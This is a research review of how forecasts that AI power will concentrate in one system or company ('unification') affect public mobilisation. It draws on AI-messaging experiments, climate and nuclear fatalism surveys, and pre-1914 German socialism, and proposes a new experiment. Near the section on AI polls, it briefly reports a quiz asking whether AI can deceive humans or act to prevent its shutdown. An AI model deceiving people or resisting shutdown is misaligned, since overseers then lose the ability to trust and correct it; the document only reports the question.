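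## Experiments on how people respond to forecasts about AI

No published experiment appears to have told people that AI will unify and then recorded what they did. Researchers have tested other messages about AI, and a few asked people to sign petitions as well as give opinions. These experiments are more relevant than those on climate change, but their participants read about what AI might do to workers, elections or humanity, not about one AI system or company gaining decisive power over the rest.

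### A politician's speech about AI and jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read no speech, and the rest each read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. The optimistic speech said that automation and AI "will lead to a better future" with new jobs. The pessimistic one said they "will lead to a worse future" with fewer jobs, lower wages and the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and described both possibilities.

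The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also offered three petitions on the website Change.org, one to match each speech, and asked people which they would sign, if any. Among people who had read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed these figures as follows, in percentage points:

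| Speech | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No detectable change |

The pessimistic speech made more people want action, but it did not make more people willing to sign, nor did it make people give up. The balanced speech reduced signing the most, even though it was the only one that called the future uncertain. This fits poorly with the idea that certainty discourages people.

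The drops in signing also reflect more than a drop in resistance. The balanced speech mostly reduced support for the optimistic petition, so most of the people it put off had been ready to promote AI rather than restrain it. The optimistic speech mostly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, perhaps because it reassured people who had been worried.

Battiston and colleagues concluded that making AI a political issue reduces mobilization, and suggested that this helps explain why politicians avoid it. But when they analysed the countries separately, signing fell clearly only in the United States, by about 5 points after both the optimistic and the balanced speech. The estimates for Germany and Italy were also negative, but small enough to be due to chance. Only about 3 per cent of participants went on to sign a petition on the website, and the researchers could not tell which speech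 those people had read.

The promises in the speeches may also have affected signing. Each speech included the words "My commitment to you" and promised policies that would promote AI, protect workers from it, or both. Someone who has just read a politician's promise to act has less reason to sign a petition asking politicians to act. If the promises lowered signing in all three groups that read a speech, alarm at the pessimistic forecast may have raised it again in one of them, leaving no visible change. The people who read nothing saw neither a forecast nor a promise, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

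Tiredness could have had the same effect, because readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

Leaders who forecast AI unification may also promise to manage it. Their listeners might then stop campaigning against it because they trust that promise, rather than because they think resistance is hopeless. If so, persuading them that resistance can succeed would do little good.

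None of the petitions asked anyone to stop AI. The pessimistic one accepted the "march of technology" and asked for a fair transition, so signing it was closer to trying to influence how AI is adopted than to trying to prevent it. The closest option to resisting unification was breaking up the big technology companies, which appeared on a list of policies. Support for breaking up or more strictly regulating these companies seemed to rise slightly after all three speeches, even the optimistic one.

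The pessimistic speech seemed to mobilise some people, raising willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people outside work, education and training. These groups may have more free time, which would make it easier for them to act. But the study compared a dozen groups, so a couple of the differences could be due to chance.

About two months later, a second survey of 2,991 of the participants found no remaining differences in the policies the groups wanted. Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have outweighed the effect of a single speech. The effect might last longer in people who hear every week that AI will unify.

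### Whether talk of inevitability breeds defeat

*Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, December 2026) criticized two US senators' remarks about how slowly Congress moves compared with AI. Kendall-Taylor, who runs the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that tests ways of talking about social issues, wrote that describing AI as unstoppable "breeds a mindset of defeat" because people conclude that there is no point in trying. He was warning that the public will fall for the Idle Argument, and that the forecast will then come true because people believed it.

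His institute's published research does not test this. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) bases its advice partly on three waves of surveys, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT's release. Participants read one short message, or none, and then answered questions about AI.

The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages in these surveys, including definitions of AI, metaphors for how it repeats the biases in its data, and appeals to values such as justice. None said that the future of AI was inevitable. The message closest to that subject described a "rigged system" in which big corporations use their control of AI to gain more wealth and power, then said "it doesn't have to be this way" and urged readers to hold the companies accountable. The surveys would have tested Kendall-Taylor's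 claim if another group had read the same message with an ending that said nothing could change the system.

The surveys measured collective efficacy only by asking whether society, the government or companies could reduce bias in AI. Someone might be confident that they could and still think it impossible to stop one company from dominating the industry. The surveys also recorded opinions and stated voting preferences, not behavior.

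The institute also held six discussion groups of six people each. After reading a definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, participants began talking about the people involved in running it, and seemed to feel that humans could decide how to use it. Participants who had feared that AI would "take over" seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious.

These discussions suggest how a sense of control might grow, but without a comparison group they cannot show how often it does. The reassurance could also leave people less inclined to campaign than before if it makes them feel more in control but convinces them that the danger is imaginary. An AI system does not need to be conscious to gain decisive power, and the companies that own AI systems could unify either way.

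### Dates, dangers and blame

According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who read the earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but their support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income hardly changed.

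This weakly supports the idea that a forecast creates urgency, though people could not learn from the dates alone whether they could still change the outcome.

Some critics worry that dramatic forecasts distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

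A forecast about a future singleton may therefore not stop people worrying about today's large AI companies. But people have limited time to act on their worries. A volunteer who spends every Tuesday evening working on an international treaty has less time to oppose a merger at home, so effort could shift from one cause to the other even if surveys showed the same level of concern about both.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and judged that the risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk that AI destroys humanity came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They point out that few people searched online for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when newspapers reported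 suicides linked to AI.

Trippenbach works for a foundation that wants more public pressure on AI companies, and argues for a campaign strategy in the paper. Still, the paper's result fits with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry much more about immediate risks. Opponents of unification may get more support by talking about a particular merger and the jobs it would eliminate than about a singleton.

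Blame may also affect how people respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that telling people about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for stopping AI development altogether. Even without this information, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported an AI ban. Jeffrey found in *Automation and the Future of Work* that people who felt more vulnerable to automation did not want more redistribution, and sometimes wanted less. But rhetoric that led them to see inequality from automation as unfair increased support for several redistributive policies.

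If this also holds for forecasts of AI unification, the reason given for it could affect how people respond as much as its stated probability does. A forecast based on companies buying their rivals gives listeners someone to blame, while one based on evolution does not. No experiment has compared the two kinds of forecast.

### Refusing something with an unavoidable flaw

An older experiment used the word "fatalism" in a different sense. Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt an AI system. Each person considered one case about hiring and one about lending, and was told that the system treated men and women unequally. Between the two cases, a third read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias and that people should therefore avoid it.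 Another third read an article arguing that a biased algorithm can still be fairer than the humans it replaces, and the rest read neither.

The first article, which the researchers called fatalistic, reduced managers' willingness to recommend the system by 0.28 standard deviations and made them expect more lawsuits. The second increased their willingness by 0.19 standard deviations.

Believing that a flaw is unavoidable can therefore make people refuse the thing that has it. These managers could easily refuse because they could keep using human recruiters. Saying that any dominant AI will inevitably abuse its power is like saying that every algorithm is biased, and might persuade a legislator to block a merger. Saying that one AI will inevitably become dominant is different because it suggests that refusing will not help.

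Even this result may not be about inevitability. The first article advised managers to avoid AI, so they may just have followed that advice. The article also did not clearly make them think that engineers would be less able to fix the bias, which a fatalist about bias should believe.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured opinions, and a recent study suggests that opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots talk to 14,779 British adults, either about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare or, in a control group, about something unrelated and non-political. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website and clicked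 the button to sign.

Conversations with the chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points.

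Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. A forecast that AI will unify might similarly change the opinions of undecided people but affect action mainly among those who already oppose unification. Researchers who tested the forecast only on the general public could miss the effect on action.

The evidence that opinion and action are unrelated is inconclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the chatbot in one study and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. All eight versions in the second study raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, which left little variation for opinions to explain. Signing a petition is also much easier than joining a campaign.

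### An experiment on unification

To find out whether inevitability itself affects effort, researchers could give several groups the same account of how AI developers might merge until one held decisive power. The account would describe the same consequences each time and contain no promises from politicians. A control group would read an unrelated text of the same length, so that tiredness affected everyone equally. The account could end in any of five ways:

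| Ending | Can people prevent unification? | Can they affect its terms? |
|---|---|---|
| It is about as likely as not | Yes | Yes |
| It will happen unless governments act within five years | Yes | Yes |
| It is the usual tendency, but there are exceptions | Sometimes | Yes |
| It will certainly happen, but its terms are open | No | Yes |
| It will certainly happen, and nothing anyone does will affect it | No | No |

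Comparing the last two groups would separate inevitability from fatalism, much as the flood experiment proposed for climate change would.

Each participant would then receive $10. They could keep it or divide it among a group that campaigns against AI mergers, a group that campaigns for public oversight of whichever AI wins, a fund to help their own country win, and an unrelated charity. Demobilized people would give less to the anti-merger group without giving more to the oversight group or the national fund. People who felt urgency would give more to the anti-merger group, and people who redirected their effort would move money from it to the oversight group or the national fund. Because participants could also keep the money, the researchers could tell whether a forecast made people more generous or only changed which cause they preferred.

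Giving away $10 is easy, so the researchers would also record who wrote to legislators, volunteered or came to meetings over the next six months. After the donations, they would ask participants how likely they thought unification was, how bad it would be and whether a coalition could prevent it. Asking earlier might affect how much people gave. The questions are necessary because people don't fully believe forecasts. If participants who read that unification was certain still put its chance at 60 per cent, the experiment would not have tested the effect of believing it was certain.

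The experiment would need about 26,000 people, or about 4,300 in each of six groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 3 percentage points in the share who sign a petition. This assumes that 45 per cent would otherwise sign, the same share as among people who read nothing in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The sample should include many people who already oppose concentrated power, since they are the most likely to change what they do.

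A second version could test whether hearing a forecast together changes its effect. Some union branches and student societies would hear it at a meeting, while members of others would read it alone. If a forecast discourages people partly because they know that others have heard it, as in the model of 460 campaigners, those who hear it at a meeting should give up more often than those who read it alone.

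Researchers would also have to avoid deceiving people, because nobody knows that unification is certain. They could quote real writers who disagree about it and attribute each opinion, but participants might find those forecasts less convincing. They could instead invent a confident forecast and explain afterwards that it was false. Explaining this the same day would prevent them from measuring effects over six months, but if they waited, some people might give up a cause they cared about because of something the researchers had made up.

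Even a well-run experiment on the public would leave out the people with the most influence over unification. An AI engineer can choose to join the leading AI company, and a government official can decide to fund a national project instead of a treaty, but few people answering an online survey have such choices. Redirection may be most common among engineers and officials. Researchers could run a smaller version of the experiment with engineers and legislators' staff, asking them to choose between real job openings or between policy briefings, rather than between charities.

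## Surveys of fatalism about climate, nuclear war and AI

Researchers can use surveys to find people who have built a fallout shelter or spent years campaigning for disarmament, and to ask them what they believe and what they have done about it. Few such people take part in a fifteen-minute online experiment. Surveys only show which beliefs and actions occur together, however, and fatalism can accompany inactivity without causing it.

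### How inactivity can lead to fatalism

Suppose 1,000 people campaign against AI mergers, and 400 of them stop because they have a baby, change jobs or get tired. Later, 200 of those 400 tell themselves that unification was unstoppable. Of the 600 who carry on, 60 also think it is unstoppable. A pollster who interviews all 1,000 will find that 23 per cent of the people who call unification unstoppable are still campaigning, compared with 73 per cent of the rest. The gap is 50 points, although nobody stopped because of the belief.

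A third factor could also cause both fatalism and inaction. Someone who feels little control over life may think that nobody can stop AI, and may also never go to meetings about anything. Campaigning can change beliefs too, since helping to win a vote gives people evidence that votes can be won.

The bias can also run the other way. People who follow AI closely may be more likely than others both to expect unification and to campaign about it, so comparing them with people who never think about AI could hide a real discouraging effect.

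The COVID-19 experiment by Hayes and Clerk shows why it is hard to infer an effect from a correlation. If fatalism's effect on support for distancing accounted for the entire −0.78 correlation between the two, the experiment's fatalistic essay should have lowered support by about 0.16 standard deviations. An experiment of that size would miss a fall that small about half the time, so the failure to detect one neither confirms nor rules out a large effect of fatalism.

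### Climate change

The broadest evidence comes from *Unstoppable climate change* (Mayer and Smith, 2019), which analysed two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and were more willing to pay to address it. People who believed climate change was unstoppable did less and were less willing to pay. The belief also altered the link between seeing danger and acting, which fits the idea that alarm does little to motivate people who think nothing will work.

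Mayer and Smith concluded that the belief "reduces" people's response, but their surveys could not show whether the belief or the weaker response came first. They also used "climate fatalism" to cover both the belief that climate change is unstoppable and the feeling that one cannot make a difference, though someone could have either without the other.

An American survey from December 2013 separated these attitudes more carefully. It was part of Climate Change in the American Mind, a joint project of researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. The analysis covered 1,310 adults and left out anyone who was very sure that global warming was not happening. The researchers compared two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt with support for climate policies and with willingness to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition or writing to officials.

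| Attitude | Typical statement | Link with willingness to act | Link with policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late to do anything | −0.29 | −0.25 |

People who scored one standard deviation higher on fatalistic doubt, but the same on the other three attitudes, were on average 0.29 standard deviations less willing to act, or about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Together, the four attitudes accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in willingness to act.

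People who doubted that others would act were slightly more willing to act themselves, and hope was more strongly linked to willingness among them. They seem to have believed that humanity could limit warming but was not doing enough, which is close to believing that an outcome will happen unless people act. A person who thinks governments could block AI mergers but probably won't try is in a similar position, and on this evidence may be a good recruit for a campaign against them.

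Fatalistic doubt and false hope had a correlation of 0.64, so people who said nothing could be done often also said that nature or technology would solve the problem. The fatalism scale also included the statement that "you can't fight Mother Nature", which would appeal to someone who thinks the warming is natural. Some of these people may have done little because they weren't worried, rather than because they despaired. People who expect a good singleton may do little for the same reason.

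The survey also asked whether one individual's actions could make any difference. People who thought they could were more willing to act, with a correlation of 0.31. But once the researchers controlled for the four kinds of hope and doubt, this answer explained only about 1 per cent more of the variation in willingness to act. The nurse in Lisbon's opinion of her own influence may therefore be a weaker guide to her politics than her opinion on whether anybody can do anything.

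Few people expressed outright fatalism unprompted. In April 2013, the same project asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening to say in their own words why they doubted that people could reduce it. Of the 469 who answered, 25 per cent said that people didn't care enough, 18 per cent mentioned greed or money, and only 6 per cent said that it was too late.

Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* later reported a higher figure. In its survey of 19,520 adults in 27 countries in early 2021, about a fifth of people under 35 said it was too late to fix climate change. The two figures are not comparable, because agreeing with a statement is easier than coming up with it unprompted, and the samples and years were different. Solitaire Townsend of Futerra, the sustainability consultancy that commissioned the poll, warned that fatalism "can become a self-fulfilling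 prophecy". That would be true only if the young people who agreed with the statement did less as a result.

The link between hope and action is just as hard to interpret. *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, an article on the Groningen psychology blog Mindwise, introduces three surveys of more than 1,000 Americans in total. The researchers wanted to test whether hoping for a better climate mostly makes people feel better without making them act. If it does, activists may be hopeful because they are active.

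### Nuclear war

Cold War psychologists asked people how likely nuclear war was and whether anyone could prevent it. The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, some dating back to 1945, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986).

The average American thought nuclear war was fairly unlikely in the next ten years. People in Pittsburgh put the chance over a lifetime at about a third, and people in Chicago put it at about a half. About 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. Seventy-seven per cent wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals together. Yet most people did not write to their representatives, join or give money to a campaign, or even sign a petition.

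Many commentators at the time took this as a sign of denial or "psychic numbing". Fiske was sceptical because most people do little in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue, and researchers who worried about nuclear war might have wrongly assumed that everyone else was worried too. She added that inaction was not irrational if people were right that their efforts would change nothing. Low turnout at protests against AI companies could also come from a lack of interest, and researchers would need polls to rule that out before blaming fatalism.

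Two small groups did act on the threat of nuclear war. Antinuclear activists campaigned to prevent it, while survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. According to Fiske, a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw found that the activists thought nuclear war was preventable but not survivable, while the survivalists thought the reverse.

Activists and survivalists both seem to have thought nuclear war more likely than other people did, though one study found otherwise for activists and another for survivalists. If so, the perceived likelihood of war does not explain why some people became activists and others survivalists. Their beliefs about what they could still affect fit the difference much better. Survivalists blamed the danger on historical forces rather than governments or citizens, and felt they had little control over their lives in general.

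Compared with the activists, the survivalists had redirected their effort from stopping the war, which they believed they could not do, to surviving it. The AI equivalent could be a company that expects one winner and prepares to be it, or a citizen who buys shares in the leading company. Unlike a family's shelter, which probably made nuclear war no more likely, a company that joins a race to build the dominant AI makes unification more likely.

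In another study in Fiske's review, Wolf, Gregory and Stephan found that people had stronger intentions to join antinuclear activities if they thought a nuclear war was both likely and severe. Intentions were also stronger among people who felt politically capable and thought that political action worked.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, reached a similar conclusion using decision theory, the study of how people choose under uncertainty. They attributed the general lack of action to a sense that individual action did not matter. They expected education about the nuclear threat to achieve little unless it also made people feel they could do something. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, research from the University of Connecticut, linked people's intentions directly to denial and to their sense of power over political events.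 It also found that frightening people increased activism among women and decreased it among men, so a study that averaged men and women together could have missed both effects.

These findings don't show that believing war could be prevented turned people into activists. Activists also tended to take part in other kinds of politics, to feel in control of their lives and to have supportive friends and relatives. A confident person with politically active friends might have joined a peace group first and learned there that citizens could stop a war.

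People who expected nuclear war also responded in different ways. Fiske described preliminary research by Hamilton and co-authors that sorted people into types. "Hedonists" thought a war was highly probable and that this justified enjoying themselves now. "Altruistic fatalists" thought a war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, so they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. A survey that counted only antinuclear activity would record an altruistic fatalist who ran a food bank as inactive.

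*The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, was broadcast in the United States in November 1983. According to one study, both viewers and people who had not watched it felt more hopeless about nuclear war afterwards. But researchers found essentially no effect on support for arms control, on how likely people thought war was, or on whether they felt able to influence the issue. Congress did not receive a surge of letters, though some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information.

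The film made war more vivid without presenting it as certain, so it tested the effect of severity rather than inevitability. It still suggests that hopelessness can rise without political support falling. A grim film about an AI dictatorship might lower people's spirits for a few weeks without changing their opinions on mergers.

This research is old and mostly American, and several of the papers in the review were unpublished. Kause, Fischer and Mian (2026) point out in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* that the last major reviews are more than three decades old. They searched for research since the Cold War and found 256 suitable results out of 18,505.

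### AI

Pollsters have asked people what they expect from AI and what they want, but seldom whether they feel able to change what happens. The question closest to one about inevitability is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

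The pollsters described "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental work. They then asked how people thought each would turn out:

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Not sure | 10% | 11% |

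Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The majorities who expected expert-level AI and who wanted heavy regulation were so large that nearly half of all adults, at a minimum, must have held both views.

Expecting AI therefore does not stop people from wanting to restrain it. But the pollsters overstated their finding when they wrote of the "perceived inevitability of development". They counted how many people expected AI without asking how sure each person was, and somebody who thinks superhuman AI is 60 per cent likely could honestly say that someone will develop it. They also asked about building the technology, which could happen in ten countries at once without AI unifying.

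The pollsters scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. The high scorers were the most likely to expect advanced AI and also the most cautious about it:

| Score on the quiz | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI | Oppose developing superhuman AI now |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 74% | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 59% | 54% | 49% |

The last column combines people who never want anyone to develop superhuman AI with people who would wait until developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe.

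This pattern fits urgency better than demobilization, but it may be partly a result of the quiz. Some questions asked whether AI can already deceive humans or act to prevent a shutdown, so people who had heard alarming news about AI would tend to score higher. Low scorers were also less likely to endorse most of the arguments in the survey, including those in favour of AI. Only 68 per cent of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91 per cent of high scorers. Some low scorers may have been less interested in the questions.

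The pattern was different when people rated their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 36 per cent thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17 per cent of those who claimed a basic understanding. The first group was also unusually likely to support unrestricted development, with 46 per cent in favour. Some of them may have worried that regulators would stop a technology they wanted.

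The question closest to unification was about the concentration of power. Sixty-five per cent of adults accepted the risk that superhuman AI would concentrate power in whoever created it as a good reason not to develop it, including 75 per cent of high scorers and 48 per cent of low scorers. But high scorers were also the most likely to call competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, at 65 per cent against 53 per cent of low scorers. Many informed people must have accepted both arguments. If they came to believe that somebody was bound to win, the argument about competition could lead them to support a race they would rather avoid.

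The survey's wording may have affected the answers. Before the questions on superhuman AI, people read that several companies intended to build it and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". They also read that critics warned of "extreme risks", while proponents expected enormous benefits. This text could have raised both expectations and concern. It probably had a limited effect on support for regulation, because pollsters with no campaign to promote have found similar majorities.

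The share of American adults who said that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent. About half also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected (51 per cent). Demand for government action grew slightly, rather than collapsing, as the public became more pessimistic about jobs.

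Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with the same 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Across the full samples, the share who said that the government had done too little rose from 65 to 68 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative hardly moved, from 42 to 39 per cent.

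People became no gloomier about AI as a whole, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. A Quinnipiac University poll in March, which asked a different question, had found 65 per cent opposed. Of those opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent cited water use. Perhaps few of them were thinking about concentrated power, but a town can refuse planning permission for a data centre and has no comparable way to refuse a singleton. Opposition may have risen partly because people felt it might work, though neither poll tested that.

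Neither poll's report includes a question about whether people thought AI's course was inevitable, felt powerless, or had written a letter or attended a meeting. A person who tells the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government has done too little may believe it could do more, or may be complaining that it has already lost control.

### Expecting an outcome and giving up on it

In all three sets of surveys, many people who expected an outcome still wanted to prevent it. Antinuclear activists often rated war as more likely than other people did, and Americans who doubted others would act on the climate were slightly more willing to act themselves. Among people who took a quiz, those who most expected superhuman AI were the most cautious about it. People who thought nothing would work made less effort, but only the climate and nuclear researchers measured that belief.

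The agreement covers a narrower range of beliefs than it seems to. People in the Pittsburgh and Chicago surveys thought nuclear war was roughly 33 to 50 per cent likely, the range where effort is most valuable in the worked model. None of these surveys compared people who were 70 per cent sure with people who were 99 per cent sure, so they cannot show whether effort collapses near certainty.

National polls are also a poor way to study the people most likely to resist. If 1 per cent of Americans campaign about AI, a poll of 2,000 people will reach about 20 of them, too few to compare the fatalists with the rest. Pollsters would have to recruit campaigners directly, along with people who have recently stopped campaigning, because the beliefs of those who quit matter most.

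A panel like Annenberg's could then help to establish whether the belief or the inactivity came first. Interviewers would ask people in the spring, and again in the autumn, how likely they thought unification was, whether governments could prevent it, and what they had done about it in the past three months. If campaigners who called unification unstoppable in the spring were more likely to have quit by the autumn than equally active campaigners who did not, the belief probably came before the inactivity. If the belief appeared only after people had quit, it would look more like an excuse.

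## Historical cases: socialism before 1914 and nuclear politics after 1945

Interviewers could follow AI campaigners for a year or two to see whether fatalism came before quitting, but historians can follow believers for much longer. German socialists spent a generation expecting capitalism to collapse, and many American campaigners after Hiroshima expected either a world government or a final war. Their speeches, votes and membership figures survive, so historians can compare what these people thought was bound to happen with what they did about it.

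### Socialists who expected capitalism to collapse

In 1891, a year after the German government's ban on socialist organisations lapsed, the Social Democratic Party (SPD) adopted a new programme at Erfurt. It opened with a forecast of consolidation, in which huge enterprises displace small ones and a small number of capitalists and landowners end up with a monopoly of the means of production. In German History in Documents and Images' translation, *The Erfurt Program*, economic development "invariably leads to the ruin of small business". In another translation, the Social Democratic Party of Germany's *Erfurt Programme*, small producers go under "by a necessity of nature".

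According to the programme, the next step depended on people. Social ownership would turn big enterprises from a source of misery into a source of welfare, but achieving it could "only be the work of the working class", which first had to win political power. The equivalent claim about AI would be that unification is certain but its terms are not yet settled.

Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, drafted this part of the programme. He thought capitalism's breakdown was unavoidable because economic change would drive exploited people to rise against it, the kind of inevitability Cohen later described. In 1893 he called the SPD a revolutionary party but not one that makes revolutions. He wrote that it could no more create the revolution than its opponents could prevent it.

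Kautsky's party remained politically active. The same programme demanded an eight-hour day, votes for women, free medical care and a ban on paid work for children under 14. The SPD's vote rose from 1.4 million in 1890 to more than 4.2 million in 1912, over a third of the total, and by 1914 it had about a million members. Steenson's *Not One Man! Not One Penny!* describes a party that owned newspapers and publishing houses and ran insurance schemes, burial societies and travel clubs. There were socialist theatres, athletic clubs and taverns, and in some industrial areas entire socialist neighbourhoods.

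The forecast did seem to weaken the party's interest in resisting consolidation itself. In 1895 its congress rejected a plan to help small farmers keep their land. Kautsky led the opposition, arguing that socialists should not prop up a form of property that would disappear. This was redirection, since the socialists put little effort into saving small producers and a great deal into gaining control of what would replace them. Similarly, someone who expects AI developers to merge might stop opposing mergers and campaign for public ownership of the winner.

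The farmers and shopkeepers whose ruin the programme predicted fought back. In 1893 landowners and farmers founded the Agrarian League, which successfully pressed for higher grain tariffs, and small shopkeepers won special taxes on department stores. They probably did not believe the socialists' forecast, so their resistance doesn't show how people respond to something they think is certain. But the forecast did not account for that resistance. In 1899 Eduard Bernstein, another leading SPD theorist, pointed to official figures showing that small farms and firms were surviving in large numbers. Tariffs may have helped them survive, in which case the outcome the programme called a "necessity of nature" depended partly on what parliament did.

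### Did the belief make the party passive?

The historian Dieter Groh made the best-known charge against the SPD in *Negative Integration und revolutionärer Attentismus* (1973). He thought the party collected members and votes for a revolution that it expected history to bring about, while avoiding any confrontation that might lead the state to crush it. Groh called this *Attentismus*, a policy of waiting to see what happens. He called the result "negative integration", in which workers had a secure place in the party's own clubs and institutions but remained shut out of power.

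The party's record gives some support to this charge. In 1905 its congress accepted the mass strike as a way to defend political rights, but a year later the leaders agreed in effect not to use it without the trade unions' consent. On 4 August 1914, days after holding peace rallies across Germany, the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war.

But the SPD had other reasons to wait. *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model* (Nettl, 1965) examines why a party with a mass following remained without power. The emperor appointed the chancellor, who needed majorities to pass laws but did not have to share office with the parties that supplied them. The SPD could obstruct bills and question ministers, but no election result would have put it in government. It might therefore have concentrated on its own organisation even if it had not believed that socialism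 was inevitable.

Differences within the party also count against the claim that believing in capitalism's collapse made the party wait. Rosa Luxemburg was as sure as Kautsky that capitalism would collapse, yet she demanded mass strikes. Bernstein gave up the idea of collapse and recommended patient reform. Many union leaders who cared little for theory opposed mass strikes because they had members and strike funds to lose.

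The vote for war is also weak evidence that belief in inevitability weakens resistance. As the historian Pierre Broué notes, almost every socialist party supported its government when the war began. The British Labour Party did so although it had never adopted a programme like the Germans' Erfurt Programme. The Russian Bolsheviks believed in historical necessity at least as firmly as the Germans, but they opposed the war and took power in 1917. Belief in collapse probably gave cautious German leaders a respectable justification for a policy they preferred for other reasons.

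### Why determinism comforts the weak

The Italian communist leader Antonio Gramsci, writing in one of Mussolini's prisons, thought determinism could have opposite effects depending on who believed in it. In *The Modern Prince*, he wrote that for people who keep losing, it becomes "a formidable power of moral resistance". Defeated workers can tell themselves that the nature of things is on their side in the long run. He compared this to faith in providence, and thought the supposed fatalists were disguising a strong will.

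Gramsci thought the belief becomes dangerous when the weak start to lead, because they are then responsible for what happens, and someone who trusts history to solve economic problems will not solve them. He also blamed intellectuals for turning a naive popular faith into a systematic philosophy, which he said produced passivity and "imbecilic self-sufficiency". He proposed praising fatalistic Marxism for its past usefulness and then burying it. In a passage quoted in Molyneux's *Marxism & the Party*, he says that people can foresee the struggle but not its particular moments, and can "foresee" a result only to the extent that they work to bring it about.

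Gramsci offered no measurements, and his account can fit almost any outcome, because he can describe energetic believers as weak people drawing strength from their faith and idle ones as leaders or intellectuals misusing it. But his account is still relevant to AI. Determinism comforted socialists because they wanted what they thought was coming. Opponents of AI unification who accept the forecast get no such comfort, because they believe that the nature of things is against them. People who hope that one AI will win can get it, including those working for a company that is currently behind.

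### A war that seemed certain

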